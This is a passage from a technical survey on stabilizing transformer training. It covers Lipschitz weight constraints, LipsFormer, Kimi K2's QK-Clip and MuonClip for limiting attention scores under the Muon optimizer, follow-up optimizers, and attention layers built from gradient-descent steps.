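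The weight limits kept training stable in an architecture with no layer normalization, no normalization of queries and keys, and no cap on the scores. The same architecture diverged without them. Limits on the weights can therefore stabilize a model of this size in place of normalization, even when the bound they certify is useless. Small activations may also help with low-precision arithmetic, and the models already ran their matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers.

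However, the matching run needed four times as much text as the speedrun baseline, and with the same amount of text no constrained model exceeded 36.5 percent. Some of the gap between largest activations of 160 and 148,480 may come from the activation function, since the speedrun baseline squares the output of ReLU and the constrained models use GELU. The Modula baseline's largest activation was only 1,464. Newhouse and colleagues also leave open whether training would stay stable at larger scales.

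They compared their models with LipsFormer, a 2023 design for image transformers that replaces the components without a Lipschitz constant. CenterNorm, its substitute for layer normalization, subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread, a step that can amplify small differences. Its attention scores depend on the angle between query and key, and a learned factor scales down each residual branch. LipsFormer normalizes the weights at the start but does not limit them during training. In the NanoGPT test it reached 30.1 percent accuracy, and its Lipschitz bound after training was about 10¹³⁰. The tested version adds a small constant to the denominator when it normalizes queries and keys. The official code sets that constant to zero, which may leave the network without a finite bound.

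### Limits on query and key weights in large models

Large language models generally keep their normalization layers, and developers limit only the weights that determine attention scores. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, explains why these weights are the ones to watch. A score before scaling satisfies

|qᵢ · kⱼ| ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖,

with ordinary Euclidean and spectral norms. Normalization bounds the lengths of xᵢ and xⱼ, so scores can grow without limit only if the spectral norm of W_q or W_k does. When one score is much larger than the rest, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and training can become unstable. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, scores soon exceeded 1,000 under plain Muon.

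The Kimi team found that this happens more often with Muon than with AdamW. They hypothesize that because Muon's updates have equal singular values in every direction, they are more likely to line up with a large singular direction of the weights and enlarge it. Weight decay's cap on the weight norm is too high to prevent this. Kimi K2's training recipe scales each update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. For a side of 7,168, the model's width, the update has a norm of about 17, so a decay coefficient of 0.1 would cap the weight norm at about 170.

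The team's remedy, QK-Clip, records the largest score S in each attention head during the forward pass. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the optimizer multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(τ/S) after the update. With τ = 100 and S = 400, this halves both matrices, and the score falls to 100. MuonClip combines Muon with this step. Unlike a spectral constraint, QK-Clip limits only the scores that occur in training, so a head's matrices can keep large spectral norms as long as no input in the training batch produces a score above τ.

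The Kimi team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a clipping threshold of τ = 100 and saw no sudden jumps in the training error. QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7 percent of the heads in the first 70,000 steps, and after that all scores stayed below 100 without clipping. In a pair of 3-billion-parameter models, clipping at a strict threshold of 30 barely changed the error. There was no full-size run without clipping, so the evidence that clipping kept Kimi K2 stable comes mainly from the growth of the scores in the 53-billion-parameter model.

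Other developers have adopted the method. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes adding MuonClip to a software library for large-scale training. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using QK-Clip in a model whose query heads share keys, and changing how the rescaling is divided between the two matrices to account for the sharing.

High attention scores do not always lead to instability. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of up to about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B, an already trained model. Between 26 and 28 of its heads exceeded Kimi K2's threshold of 100. During further training with either AdamW or Muon, the global maximum stayed within 1 percent of its starting value, so clipping was unnecessary. Small models may not show the problem. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative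 Memory Learning* (2025) found no explosion of scores in a 160-million-parameter NanoGPT with normalization inside its attention blocks. Newhouse and colleagues' models are about the same size, so they are a weak test of whether weight limits would prevent this failure in a much larger network.

QK-Clip also leaves the value, output and MLP matrices unconstrained. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, argue that it treats only a symptom of Muon's update, which makes large changes even in directions where the running average of gradients is small. Their optimizer reduces only the singular values of that average above a threshold. A fast version trained NanoGPT models stably in settings where existing Muon variants diverged. *Muown* (2026) traces the growth of spectral norms under Muon to the row lengths of the weight matrices. In a model with 500 million parameters, the spectral norm and the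 length of the longest row rose together under Muon. Fixing the row lengths at their initial values stopped the steady growth of the spectral norm and prevented a divergence at a high learning rate.

### Later designs with a guaranteed constant

Another approach builds attention from steps of gradient descent. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses attention layers of this kind, which have Lipschitz constant 1 as long as the inputs come from a bounded region. The principle is easiest to see for a step

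x ← x − τ∇g(x),

where g is a convex function and τ is now the step size. The Jacobian of this step is I − τH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g. Since g is convex, H has no negative eigenvalues. If none of them exceeds 2/τ, every eigenvalue of I − τH lies between −1 and 1. The matrix is symmetric, so its spectral norm is then at most 1, and the layer is non-expansive.

Attention fits this pattern when the keys kⱼ are fixed. The function g(x) = log Σ exp(kⱼ · x) is convex, and its gradient is the softmax-weighted average of the keys. The eigenvalues of its Hessian H are at most the squared length of the longest key, so the step size has to shrink as the keys grow. In self-attention the keys come from the input, so a fixed step size requires bounded inputs.
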